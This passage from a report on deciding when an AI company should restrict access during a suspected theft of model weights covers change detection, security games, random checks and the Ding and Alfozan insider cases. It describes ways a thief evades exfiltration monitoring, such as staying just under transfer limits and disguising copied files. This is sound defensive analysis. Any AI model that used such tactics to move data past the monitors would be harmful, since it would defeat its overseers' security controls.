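Shiryaev's optimal threshold already accounts for the value of waiting. The defender acts once the expected loss from a false alarm is no greater than the expected loss from taking another reading and continuing optimally. However, his model adds the same loss for every reading by which the defender is late. That suits a leaking pipe better than a theft of weights, where most of the harm may come when the copy is complete. A developer can still use his formula for the probability that a theft has begun, but should calculate the threshold from its own losses.

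### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total instead of a probability, so it needs no estimate of how likely a theft is to begin. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, the defender adds the logarithm of each likelihood ratio to the total and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

new total = max(0, old total + log L)

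The table uses logarithms to base 2, so a likelihood ratio of 8 adds 3 and a ratio of 1/4 subtracts 2. Day 2 would take the total from 1 to −1, so it resets to zero. Without the reset, months of normal readings would build up a large negative total, which evidence of a theft would have to cancel out before anyone noticed. A threshold of 5 would trigger an alarm on day 6, and a threshold of 10 on day 8. A threshold of 1 would trigger a false alarm on day 1.

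Xie and colleagues show the same trade-off in a harder case. At reading 500, the average of their simulated data rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2 on their scale, CUSUM detected the change 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at reading 112.

Reducing false alarms takes little extra time when the signal is strong. In simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee, the change to be detected raised the average reading by one standard deviation. With a loose threshold for Shiryaev's rule, 12 percent of runs gave a false alarm, meaning one that came before the change, and the average delay was 6.9 readings. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 0.06 percent of runs and raised the average delay to 18.6 readings. If readings arrive every minute, an average delay of about 19 minutes leaves nearly half an hour to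 stop a 48-minute theft, but if they arrive every hour, both thresholds are far too slow.

For CUSUM, the average delay is roughly

delay = log(average number of readings between false alarms) / D

where D is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio during a theft. When the average reading rises by one standard deviation, D is 0.5 in natural logarithms. Allowing one false alarm per thousand readings gives a delay of about 14 readings, and allowing one per million only doubles it to 28. But if the theft shifts the readings half as much, D falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and the delay becomes four times as long. A developer may therefore gain more from better sensors than from a carefully tuned threshold. The formula also assumes that the thief ignores the detector. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that an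 attacker who knows the defender's limit on false alarms can make the delay far longer.

Both methods require likelihood ratios, so the defender must know what a theft would look like in the readings. Xie and colleagues describe two solutions for a defender with several possible patterns in mind. The defender can calculate the total for each pattern and use the highest, or take a weighted average across the patterns. Neither solution is likely to help with a theft that leaves no trace in the data.

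### What if nobody knows the prior or the loss?

A developer has to guess two of the most important numbers in these calculations, so the results are less precise than they look. The first is the prior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, whereas RAND had counted one or two irreversible leaks by 2024. Neither figure helps much in estimating how often a capable state tries to steal from a particular company.

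The loss is just as hard to estimate. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could erase years of national technological advantage, and much of that harm would fall on people outside the company. If the company would lose 10,000 units and society as a whole 100,000, one alert would justify stage 2 based on the company's loss alone, but stage 3 based on society's.

Lee and colleagues warn that putting a number on every cost in security usually gives misleading results, and they recommend comparing relative sizes instead. Ulvila and Gaffney are more optimistic and suggest estimating the cost of a response by listing its steps, preferably using an organisation's own records rather than industry surveys. That could work for the cost of restrictions, especially after a rehearsal. It works much less well for the loss of frontier weights, because hardly any developer has experienced one.

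A developer can instead try a wide range of values and see whether the decision changes. This helps because, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows, an error in a probability adds to the expected cost only when it changes the action. The next table varies the prior and the loss by a factor of 100 each and shows the highest stage worth imposing after a single alert.

| Loss | Prior 0.01% (belief 0.9%) | Prior 0.1% (belief 8.3%) | Prior 1% (belief 48%) |
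|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 1 |
| 10,000 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 2 |
| 100,000 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 3 |

Stage 1 is worthwhile in eight of the nine cases, so the engineer on duty can impose it without agreement on the numbers. Whether stage 3 is worthwhile depends almost entirely on the loss. Ranges of estimates are therefore enough to decide on the less disruptive restrictions but not on stage 3, and someone still has to choose the ranges.

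Worst-case rules don't use a prior. Under the simplest one, a company chooses the restriction with the lowest worst-case total cost. In the original example, that cost is 10,000 units at stage 0, 6,010 at stage 1, 3,210 at stage 2 and 2,710 at stage 3. A company that followed this rule would therefore isolate its weights every day, whatever the evidence.

CUSUM uses the worst case more sensibly. Once the defender sets a limit on false alarms, a slightly modified CUSUM gives the shortest possible detection delay for the worst possible starting time. *On robust stopping times for detecting changes in distribution* (Golubev and Safarian, 2018) proposes other rules that need no prior for the starting time but come close to the delays of rules that have one. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) extends the worst-case approach to readings whose exact patterns the defender doesn't know.

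But the defender still has to choose the limit on false alarms, based on the potential loss from a theft and the cost of restrictions. In the simulations in *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (2025), low alarm thresholds stopped almost all data theft, but constant inspections could cost more than they saved. Intermediate thresholds did better. A company that chooses a limit of one false alarm a month over one a year is implicitly judging what its weights are worth.

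Executives can also agree on the thresholds before an incident, in terms that the engineer on duty can check. For example, one alert might mean stage 1, and an alert plus an independent report might mean stage 2. Agreeing early lets them settle disagreements when no product launch is at stake and nobody is tired, though it won't make their estimates more accurate. They can also check a proposed threshold by calculating the value it implies for the weights. If they would refuse to isolate at a belief of 31 percent, they are valuing the weights at less than about 26,000 units, since 2,000 / (0.31 × 0.25) ≈ 26,000. If that value seems too low, they should choose a lower threshold.

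There is little public evidence that developers have decided how much suspicion justifies each restriction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of zero for the thresholds in its plans to contain its models, because none had numbers. The company had promised controls that would make its weights "extremely difficult" to steal. That promise concerned everyday security as models become more capable, but a company that hasn't quantified its everyday security will probably struggle to set thresholds for responding to a suspected theft.

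Agreed thresholds can fail too. A manager who wants to keep a training run going may argue that the probability of theft is only 75 percent, and nobody can prove that it is 85. Triggers based on specific events are harder to argue with, but they can't cover every combination of evidence. Thresholds also go out of date. If the company's next model is worth ten times as much as its last one, the old thresholds are ten times too high.

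## How does the timing change when the attacker adapts?

A thief who knows a company's thresholds can stay below them. Suppose a company restricts access whenever an account sends out more than 100 gigabytes in a day. A thief who knows this limit can send 99 gigabytes a day without triggering the restriction, and have the whole 3.6-terabyte file after 37 days, or a copy compressed 14-fold after three. The thresholds in the previous section share this weakness because they rest on the assumption that the thief does not react.

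Security games drop that assumption. They are mathematical models in which an attacker and a defender each choose a strategy, and the result for each depends on both choices. Researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

In *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game*, the thief chooses a route and a speed, and the defender sets an alarm threshold for each network link. When there was more data to steal, the thief took longer (280 to 350 rounds instead of 40 to 50) and kept the speed roughly constant, because speed triggers alarms. The thief also got out about the same amount before an alarm, which in the basic case averaged 1.1 of the 20 units available. The thief therefore got a smaller share of a larger file, which helps the defender if part of a model is worth far less than all of it, as Brown and colleagues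 assume. But the thief in this game earns something for every unit stolen, and one who needed a complete copy might choose a different speed.

In the same game, when one link in a route had steadier traffic than the other, the defender did best with a tighter threshold on the steadier link, where extra data stands out and false alarms are rare. At an AI company, the link out of weight storage may be steadier than the links that carry customers' answers, which would make it the better place for a tight threshold.

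Rinberg and colleagues, who proposed re-running a sample of customers' requests, also define a security game specifically for weights. The defender benefits from the size of the weights and the predictability of a model's work, while the attacker benefits from the huge number of legitimate customer requests. They study whether a thief can hide stolen data in the model's answers, but they don't address when the company should restrict access.

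### A game with a hidden intruder

The closest match to the timing problem comes from general computer security. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) models intrusion as a game between an attacker and a defender, whose organisation serves customers through a public gateway that the attacker can also use. The game moves in 30-second steps, and at each step the defender can't see whether an intrusion is under way.

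The attacker has two moves, starting the intrusion and abandoning it. The defender has a limited number of actions and has to take them in a fixed order, from the least to the most drastic. The last action blocks all outside access and ends the game. At each step, both sides decide at the same time whether to make their next move or wait. An intrusion has some chance of failing at each step, and that chance grows as the defender takes more actions.

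At each step, the defender sees only the total of the alerts, weighted by priority. The attacker sees everything, including the alerts and the defender's past actions, and can therefore calculate the defender's belief. Most real attackers know less, but this is a sensible assumption for a cautious defender. Hammar and Stadler (2022) explain in an earlier version of the work, *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, that the defender's strategy should also hold up against attackers with inside information about the monitoring.

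The defender updates its belief p in two steps, much as in Shiryaev's rule. It first allows for what the attacker may have done since the last reading:

q = (p × s + (1 − p) × a) / (p × s + 1 − p)

Here a is the probability that an attacker who has not yet started an intrusion starts one now, and s is the probability that an existing intrusion lasts another step. The defender then applies Bayes' rule to the new alert total, as before.

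If p is 10 percent, a is 5 percent and s is 90 percent, q is 13.6 percent. An alert total that is four times as probable during an intrusion as without one then raises the defender's belief to 39 percent. If intrusions never ended, the formula for q would be Shiryaev's, with a in place of his constant ρ. Unlike ρ, a depends on the attacker's strategy, and the attacker can choose to start when the defender's belief is low.

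The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The defender loses 1 point for each step it does nothing during an intrusion. It also loses points for acting when there is no intrusion, and gains points for acting during one. The next table lists the points for each of the seven actions in the experiment.

| Order | Action | Points lost if there is no intrusion | Points gained if there is one |
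|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revoke user certificates and recover accounts | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| 2 | Block suspicious network addresses | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 3 to 6 | Drop traffic that raises alerts, one priority class at a time | 0.4 to 1 | 4 to 10 |
| 7 | Block the gateway | 2 | 20 |

### The threshold theorem

Hammar and Stadler prove that, whatever strategy the attacker follows, the defender has a best reply made up of thresholds. Write α₁ for the threshold when one action is left, α₂ when two are left, and so on up to α_L when all L are left. With l actions left, the defender should take the next one exactly when

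belief ≥ α_l, where α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ α_L

So the required belief never falls as the defender moves from revoking certificates to blocking the gateway.

The proof needs a condition on the alerts, called total positivity of order 2. If f(x | 1) is the probability of an alert total x during an intrusion and f(x | 0) is its probability otherwise, then for every y larger than x,

f(y | 1) × f(x | 0) ≥ f(x | 1) × f(y | 0)

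A higher alert total must be at least as strong evidence of an intrusion as a lower one. Hammar and Stadler checked this condition for about 72 million combinations in their measurements, and nearly all satisfied it.

The condition could fail at an AI company because an intruder might switch off logging, which makes an unusually low alert total suspicious too. The company can fix this by ranking readings by their likelihood ratio instead of by alert count. When there are only two possible states, this ranking always satisfies the condition.

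The last action needs the highest belief mainly because the defender has no actions left after using it. A defender who wrongly revokes certificates still has six actions for the real intrusion, but one who wrongly blocks the gateway has none. The loss from using the last action wrongly explains only a small part of the difference. In the table, every action gains ten times as much when it is right as it loses when it is wrong. A defender who considered only the current step would take the first action at a belief of 6.9 percent and the last at 8.7 percent.

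The three thresholds in the previous section rose because isolation cost ten times as much as narrowing access and removed less additional risk. That reason still applies when the thief adapts, so the developer then has two reasons to wait longer before isolating the weights than before using the cheaper stages.

The attacker's best strategy also has thresholds. Suppose the defender becomes more likely to act as its belief that an attack is under way rises, and is certain to act when that belief reaches 100 percent. The attacker then does best to start an intrusion only while the chance of a defensive action is low, and to abandon the intrusion once that chance is high enough.

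### How the strategy performed

To see what alerts look like in practice, Hammar and Stadler built a working copy of a 31-device network with simulated customers. They attacked it with scans, password guessing and known exploits, and recorded alerts over 23,000 time steps, about eight days of network time. They then had a simulated attacker and defender play each other repeatedly. In each round, each side learned the best reply it could find to the other's current strategy and mixed it with its earlier replies. The strategies stabilized after about 100 rounds.

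Hammar and Stadler compared the result with two fixed rules. One was to take a defensive action whenever there was any alert. The other was to act once Snort, a widely used program that inspects network traffic, had dropped 100 packets.

| Defender's rule | Average length of an intrusion | Effect on traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned strategy | 2 steps (1 minute) | Blocked the most attacker traffic |
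| Snort rule | 3 steps (90 seconds) | Blocked the least customer traffic, slightly less than the learned strategy |
| Act on any alert | Close to 0 | Blocked the most customer traffic and the least attacker traffic |

The excellent figure for acting on any alert is misleading. That defender had usually taken all seven actions, including blocking the gateway, before an attack began, so intrusions were short because the organisation had already shut itself off. A developer that judged its security team only by how long intrusions lasted could reward the same mistake.

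Both fixed rules did worse as the attacker learned to play against them, while the learned strategy improved. This difference matters more than the resulting advantage over Snort, which is only 30 seconds. A company that tests its thresholds only against recorded attacks would miss the kind of decline seen in the fixed rules.

None of these times is a good forecast for weight theft. The simulated attackers used noisy methods, but a thief with an engineer's stolen session may trigger almost no alerts. The attacker in the game also chooses only when to start and stop, while a real thief can copy more slowly, which makes the alerts less informative. Each of the defender's seven actions in the game takes effect within a step, so the defender can use them all in three and a half minutes, but narrowing access to weights may take an hour.

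### Why act at random?

The learned strategy's probability of acting rises gradually with the belief, rather than jumping at one exact value. This is partly because the algorithm represents each threshold as a smooth curve and averages over earlier strategies, but there is also a good reason for the gradual rise.

If the defender always restricted access when its belief that a theft was under way reached 40 percent, an attacker who could calculate that belief would continue at 39 percent and leave at 40. The defender could catch this attacker by acting at 35 percent, but the attacker would learn to leave earlier. If the attacker stopped attacking, every alert would be false and the defender would do better to wait, which would make attacking worthwhile again. A defender who acts with some probability over a range of beliefs leaves the attacker no fixed threshold to stay safely below.

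The randomness depends on the intrusion being hidden. Hammar and Stadler also show that if the defender's belief in an intrusion were zero exactly when there was none, there would be a predictable equilibrium in which the defender acts whenever its belief is above zero and the attacker never starts.

Random thresholds would improve the 100-gigabyte rule at the start of this section. Suppose the company secretly picks a new random limit between 20 and 180 gigabytes each day. A thief who spreads the compressed copy evenly over three days, at 86 gigabytes a day, has about a 20 percent chance of staying under the limit every time. To be certain of staying under it, the thief has to send less than 20 gigabytes a day, which takes 13 days. However, the company would get more false alarms on days when the limit is low.

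Random checks work in a similar way. Suppose a thief already inside the network decides each night whether to copy the weights, and the company decides whether to run a thorough check of outgoing traffic. The check costs 200 units and always catches a copy in progress. If the theft succeeds, the company loses 10,000 units and the thief gains the same amount. A thief who is caught loses 2,500 units, the value of the access they had built up.

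In equilibrium, the company checks on 80 percent of nights, so the thief's expected gain from copying (20 percent of 10,000) equals the expected loss (80 percent of 2,500). The thief copies on 2 percent of nights. At that rate, the company is indifferent between checking and skipping, because the expected loss from skipping a check equals the 200 units lost by running one. The basic rule would also set the threshold for this check at 2 percent.

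### At what belief does the defender do worst?

The defender is most uncertain at a belief of 50 percent, but in Hammar and Stadler's experiment its expected score was lowest at about 25 percent. They suggest that the attacker benefits from the defender's uncertainty, but that at 50 percent the defender is already likely to take its remaining actions. At 25 percent, the defender is still quite uncertain and the attacker has more time.

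The number depends on the costs. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a related game with a single server in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* and found the worst point at about 35 percent. A developer shouldn't adopt either figure as a threshold. Still, an adaptive thief might prefer moderate suspicion like the 31 percent belief in the earlier example, which followed one alert and an independent report. A team that is comfortable staying at that level for weeks may be helping the thief.

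### One large loss at the end

As in Shiryaev's model, the defender in the game loses more with every step of delay. That fits an attacker who takes over more servers as time passes, but not a theft that does most of its harm when the copy is complete. This difference changes the defender's decisions late in the theft.

Suppose a theft takes six hours, which is about the minimum time needed to transfer a copy compressed 14-fold when transfers are limited to 1 terabyte a day. Isolation costs 2,000 units, always stops the transfer, and is the only restriction available. The table compares a loss of 10,000 units spread evenly over the six hours with the same loss occurring entirely at the end.

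| Hours since the theft began | Preventable loss if harm is spread evenly | Threshold | Preventable loss if harm comes at the end | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 20% |
| 3 | 5,000 | 40% | 10,000 | 20% |
| 5 | 1,667 | Never worthwhile | 10,000 | 20% |

If the harm builds up steadily, isolation becomes less worthwhile with each hour, and after five hours its downsides outweigh the harm it could still prevent. But isolation is as worthwhile in the sixth hour as in the first if the harm comes at the end, so a security team that has lost five hours shouldn't assume it is too late.

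The value of waiting also changes as the theft progresses. With three hours left before the theft is complete, the company can take an hour for another check and lose nothing, as long as isolation still works afterwards. In the last hour, the same delay could let the attacker finish. If the company knows how far the theft has got, it should wait for more evidence early on and act on its current belief near the end.

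The defender usually doesn't know when the copying began. If the theft is equally likely to be at any point in its six hours, it has a one in six chance of finishing within the next hour. The expected loss from waiting an hour is then 10,000 / 6, or 1,667 units, multiplied by the defender's belief that a theft is under way. This equals the hourly loss in the version that spreads the loss evenly over the six hours. Counting a loss at each step is therefore a reasonable approximation when the defender has no idea when the copying began. It is a poor one when traffic logs show the starting time, because the defender can then estimate the loss more accurately, which is another reason to keep those logs.

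The thief's decisions also change as the copy nears completion. Suppose the company has a 10 percent chance of stopping the theft in each hour. The thief has a 53 percent chance of finishing with six hours to go, and a 90 percent chance with one hour to go. A thief who would have given up at the start after noticing tighter checks may continue, or hurry, when the copy is nearly complete. On an open link of 10 gigabits per second, the last tenth of a 3.6-terabyte file takes under five minutes. An egress limit prevents the thief from speeding up the transfer in this way. The attackers in Hammar and Stadler's game do not respond to being nearly finished, because their strategies do not depend on how long the intrusion has lasted.

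### When the defender has the wrong model

Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), extends the stopping game to a broader set of problems, including systems that have to keep running while an attacker controls some of their servers. Hammar's main criticism of earlier automated responses is that researchers had tested the supposedly optimal ones only on paper or in simulation. The thesis offers software for copying a network, measuring its alerts, calculating a strategy and testing it on the copy. This is a real improvement, but it isn't the same as testing on a live network, which Hammar and Stadler had decided against for their 2023 strategy for safety reasons.

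Even with a faithful copy, the defender can't know how an unknown thief will behave. The stopping game assumes that the defender knows the rules and what alerts look like during an intrusion. Hammar and colleagues drop this assumption, and they use the NotPetya attack of 2017 to explain why. Security researchers first mistook NotPetya for a version of Petya, a known ransomware program. Many organisations responded as they would to extortion, which delayed effective responses because NotPetya's makers had designed it to destroy data. An AI company could make a similar error if it mistook a slow theft of weights for distillation and spent weeks closing customer accounts.

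In Hammar and colleagues' method, the defender begins with several candidate models of the situation and a probability for each. After every reading, the defender uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the candidates that best predicted it. The defender then picks one candidate according to these probabilities, plans a few steps ahead as if that candidate were true, acts, and repeats the process. Hammar and colleagues prove that, if the situation stays the same, the probabilities eventually concentrate on the candidates that fit the evidence best.

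The test used a copy of a network with 64 virtual servers. When the defender had two candidates for how far ahead the attacker planned, it settled on the right one after five steps. With two candidates for the number of customers, it took 18 steps. The defender learned more slowly when it had more candidates, and it never settled when the number of customers kept changing. It also performed worse as the error in its model grew. In a test where the pattern of alerts changed halfway through, the method adapted and was better than two fixed Snort rules at balancing the need to block the attacker against the need to keep access open for customers.

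The best-fitting candidate can still be wrong. If none of the candidates is a slow theft through customer accounts, the method may strongly favor the nearest innocent explanation, such as a group of unusually busy customers. A developer also gets new evidence about normal traffic every minute but may never have seen a serious attempt on its weights. The method is therefore more useful for updating the estimated false alarm rate than for learning how thieves behave. The developer has to supply the candidates for thieves' behavior itself, including some it considers unlikely.

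Some later research is about recovery after an organisation has discovered an attack. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) uses a language model to propose actions based on incident logs, with the aim of restoring the system as quickly as possible. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) adds a decision about which damaged component to repair first. Both could help after a break-in, but recovery time is the wrong target for a theft of weights, because a company could quickly restore every server and still have lost the model.

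### FlipIt

In the stopping game, the defender receives alerts. Sometimes there are none, as when a thief quietly obtains a password and nothing in the logs looks odd. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) studied this case in *FlipIt*. Two players compete for one resource, such as a password, an encryption key or a server. Either can make a move to take control at any time. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time they hold the resource, minus a penalty for their moves.

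Suppose both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point, and the defender moves at least as often as the attacker. If the defender moves d times a day and the attacker a times a day, then

attacker's share of the time = a / (2 × d)

For example, if a company changes a credential every 20 days and a thief steals it every 200 days, one in ten of the company's 20-day intervals contains a theft. On average, the thief then has the credential for half of that interval, or 5 percent of the time overall.

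Those intervals are the equilibrium when a change costs the company as much as one day of control is worth and a theft costs the thief as much as ten. In general, if the defender's cost k_D is lower than the attacker's cost k_A, the equilibrium rates are

d = 1 / (2 × k_A) and a = k_D / (2 × k_A²)

The thief's 5 percent share of the time only just offsets the penalty for the thefts, leaving a score of zero. If the company changes the credential slightly more often than every 20 days, each theft gives the thief fewer than ten days of control on average but still deducts ten days from the thief's score. The thief then does best by giving up. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that a defender should make its own moves as little burden as possible. At an AI company, that could mean automating key rotation so that it no longer breaks services or takes up an engineer's afternoon.

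Changing passwords at regular intervals is a good choice only if the thief can't tell when the last change took place. Against such a thief, van Dijk and colleagues prove that regular changes beat randomly spaced ones made at the same average rate. But a thief with a stolen password can detect a change by trying to log in. If the company changes passwords on a fixed schedule, the thief can steal the new one right after each change and keep control nearly all the time.

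The defender can solve this by drawing each interval from an exponential distribution, so that the chance of a change in the next hour is the same no matter how long ago the last one was. Knowing when the last change happened then doesn't help the thief. In experiments, the defender did even better by adding a short fixed wait after each change before starting the random interval.

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to resetting passwords, rotating keys, rebuilding virtual machines and auditing cloud services. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extended it to several resources at once. This is closer to a theft of weights, because a thief may need both an account and a server.

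In all of these uses, the defender can take the resource back, but it can't take back copied weights. Van Dijk and colleagues limit the game to attackers who want lasting control, not those with a single mission.

Regular credential changes can still interrupt a slow theft. During the compressed 188-day theft described earlier, a company that changes credentials every 20 days would force the thief to steal new ones about nine times. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of discovery, the thief has only a 39 percent chance of getting through all nine, before counting the risk from the transfer itself. For a six-hour theft, the chance that a scheduled change happens during the transfer is a little over 1 percent. Scheduled changes are therefore a useful precaution against slow thefts, but a company that suspects a fast one has to change credentials without waiting for the next scheduled date.

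### When does announcing a policy deter a thief?

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy first, and the other sees it before choosing. FlipIt shows why a defender may want to go first. At the equilibrium where the company changes the credential every 20 days, it scores 0.90, which is 0.95 for controlling the credential 95 percent of the time minus 0.05 for the changes. If it commits to a change every 19 days and the thief believes it, the thief stays away and the company's score rises to about 0.95.

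The announcement works only because the company has committed to changing the credential. Otherwise, the company could save money by stopping once the thief has given up, and if the thief expects that, the announcement has no effect.

The nightly check is a second example. Without an announcement, the company's expected loss is 200 units a night, 160 from checks and 40 from successful thefts. If the company commits to checking slightly more than 80 percent of the time, the thief no longer expects to gain from copying the weights, and the company loses only the roughly 160 units from checks. How often it has to check depends on how much a thief would lose if caught.

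| Thief's loss if caught | Share of nights the company must check | Company's cost per night |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 |
| 500 | 95% | 190 |
| 2,500 | 80% | 160 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 100 |

Announcing checks does little to deter a thief with nothing to lose, which may describe a criminal working from abroad with a cheap stolen password. An intelligence service that has spent two years getting into a company has much more to lose, because discovery could end the operation and expose its methods. It can also wait, and may look for a route that the announced checks do not cover.

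In Hammar and Stadler's game, announcing the defender's policy would neither help nor hurt the defender. The game is zero-sum, so the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees the best result it can be sure of, even if the attacker knows the strategy in full. Announcing a policy helps when the thief stands to lose something that the company does not gain, such as a carefully built foothold.

*A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* cites two earlier Stackelberg models of data theft. One covers attackers who know different amounts about the network, and the other covers where to place detectors to catch data leaving through networks of hijacked computers. Neither is about model weights, and it is unknown how large the deterrent effect would be on a state that wants a frontier model.

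A company that wants to deter thieves should announce how often it checks, but not when it checks or exactly what triggers an alarm. In the example above, it would lose nothing by revealing that it inspects outgoing traffic on four nights out of five, chosen at random. If it revealed the 100-gigabyte limit, thieves could avoid the alarm by sending 99. It should also choose the nights with a random number generator, since tired staff will tend to skip inconvenient nights and a thief may notice the pattern.

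Keeping the checks running is harder. If the policy works, they will find nothing for months, and someone will eventually propose stopping them to save the 160 units a night. If the company agreed, it would be back where it started, except that the thief might learn of the change before the security team had thought through its consequences.

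## What if the suspect has legitimate access?

Most thieves in these games have to break in or steal a password first. An insider already has an account, a badge and a reason to be in the building. The evidence against an insider is therefore weaker, because much of what an inside thief does is ordinary work.

Suppose an engineer's job involves reading the full weight file on half of working days. A thief would certainly read it on the day of the theft, so a read is only twice as likely if the engineer is stealing as if not, a likelihood ratio of 2. For someone whose job requires reading the file one day in a hundred, the ratio would be 100. Activity is therefore hardest to interpret for the people who could most easily take the weights.

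Insiders may also know what the company monitors, and it is hard to restrict their access without alerting them. An outsider whose stolen account stops working may assume the password was changed routinely, but an employee who loses access can ask colleagues whether they still have it and work out that the restriction is targeted.

Two recent criminal cases illustrate these problems. Neither is known to involve the theft of weights, but court documents give dates for many of the steps, which is rare.

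### Linwei Ding at Google

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. The stolen files described the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. The dates below come from the indictment.

| Date | What happened | Ding's access to Google's network |
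|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading company files to a personal cloud account | Normal |
| Early May 2023 | This series of uploads ends | Normal |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files to a second account while in China | Normal |
| 8 December 2023 | A Google investigator questions him about the recent uploads, and he signs a statement that he has deleted the files | Still in place |
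| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Still in place |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns | Still in place |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns that he has presented himself to investors in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive | Google suspends it, then finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home | None |

Ding knew enough about the monitoring to get around it. He pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In early December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the US office so that he would seem to be at work there while he was in China.

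Google left Ding's access in place for 21 days after questioning him on 8 December. Most of the copying had ended about seven months before the interview, and suspending his account that day could not have brought those files back. Waiting until 29 December to search his older network records did more harm. According to the Justice Department, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so the download came after the interview. If Google had found the earlier uploads on 8 December, investigators might have reached the cloud account before he downloaded the files.

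The signed statement was almost useless as evidence, because a thief would sign it as readily as an innocent employee. Ding also learned from the interview that Google had noticed something. A developer should therefore search the old logs and restrict the suspect's account before questioning them.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The second case is still before the courts. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. The table gives the prosecution's version, mainly from accounts of the complaint in Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026).

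| Date in 2026 | What prosecutors or OpenAI say happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-August | Alfozan asks an internal AI assistant which rooms host important meetings |
| 24 to 30 September | An AI chatbot account linked to his wife, whom the complaint does not charge, receives questions about building and hiding a recorder |
| About 28 September | He installs the recorder behind a television |
| 30 September | OpenAI staff find it |
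| 5 October | A newly installed camera films him looking behind the television, and security staff find a second, similar device in a bag he left in a printer room |
| 6 October | He collects the bag from lost property |
| 8 October | Prosecutors ask the court to keep the case sealed |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him and OpenAI dismisses him |

Alfozan kept some access for at least part of the nine days between the discovery and the arrest. He could still get to the conference room on 5 October, although the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says he had no authority to use it. According to the fullest account, relayed in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026), OpenAI restricted his access to its systems and offices in stages, suspended it completely, then put him on leave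 and took his work equipment. It coordinated the timing of the dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. The account does not date each step, so an outsider can't tell what he could still read on, say, 6 October.

The alleged target was conversation, and OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

The chatbot records are more specific evidence than the camera footage. Cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, but employees walk past conference rooms all the time. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* reports that some of the chatbot questions mentioned the recorder's MAC address, an identifier that manufacturers give to a single piece of network hardware. Someone who had the device would be far more likely to ask those questions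 than someone who did not, though a court would still have to decide who was using the account.

His lawyers reject the story surrounding the case, pointing out that prosecutors charged him under a recording law, not as a foreign agent, and that he had booked his flight to Saudi Arabia in advance. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that he had one-way tickets for 12 October. But according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, he also had a US citizenship interview on 6 November, which would be of little use to someone planning to disappear.

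Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October but ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). The defence's motion argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). At the hearing, however, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer (Hindustan Times, *‘No spy story’*). The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for more time.

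The two statements about trade secrets may not conflict. An engineer can have confidential material on a computer for good reasons, so finding it there doesn't show whether anyone stole it. A developer would face the same problem if it found model weights on a researcher's computer.

On the prosecution's account, the delay after 30 September was useful, because the conference room footage and the second device both date from 5 October. OpenAI might have had neither if it had shut Alfozan out on the first day. The delay was also fairly safe, because staff had already found the recorder. Waiting is riskier when the suspect can read the weights, since they could take a copy within an hour. A developer could still use the staged approach by cutting off that person's access to the weights at once and leaving their badge, email and ordinary files alone while it investigates.

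### One person, a team or everyone

Cutting off only the suspect's access is quick, but it may reveal the suspicion. The company could instead restrict a larger group that includes the suspect. The table compares these choices for a company where 200 people work with the weights and each loses 1 unit of work per day without access. If all 200 lose access, the daily loss is 200 units, the same as for narrowed access in the earlier examples.

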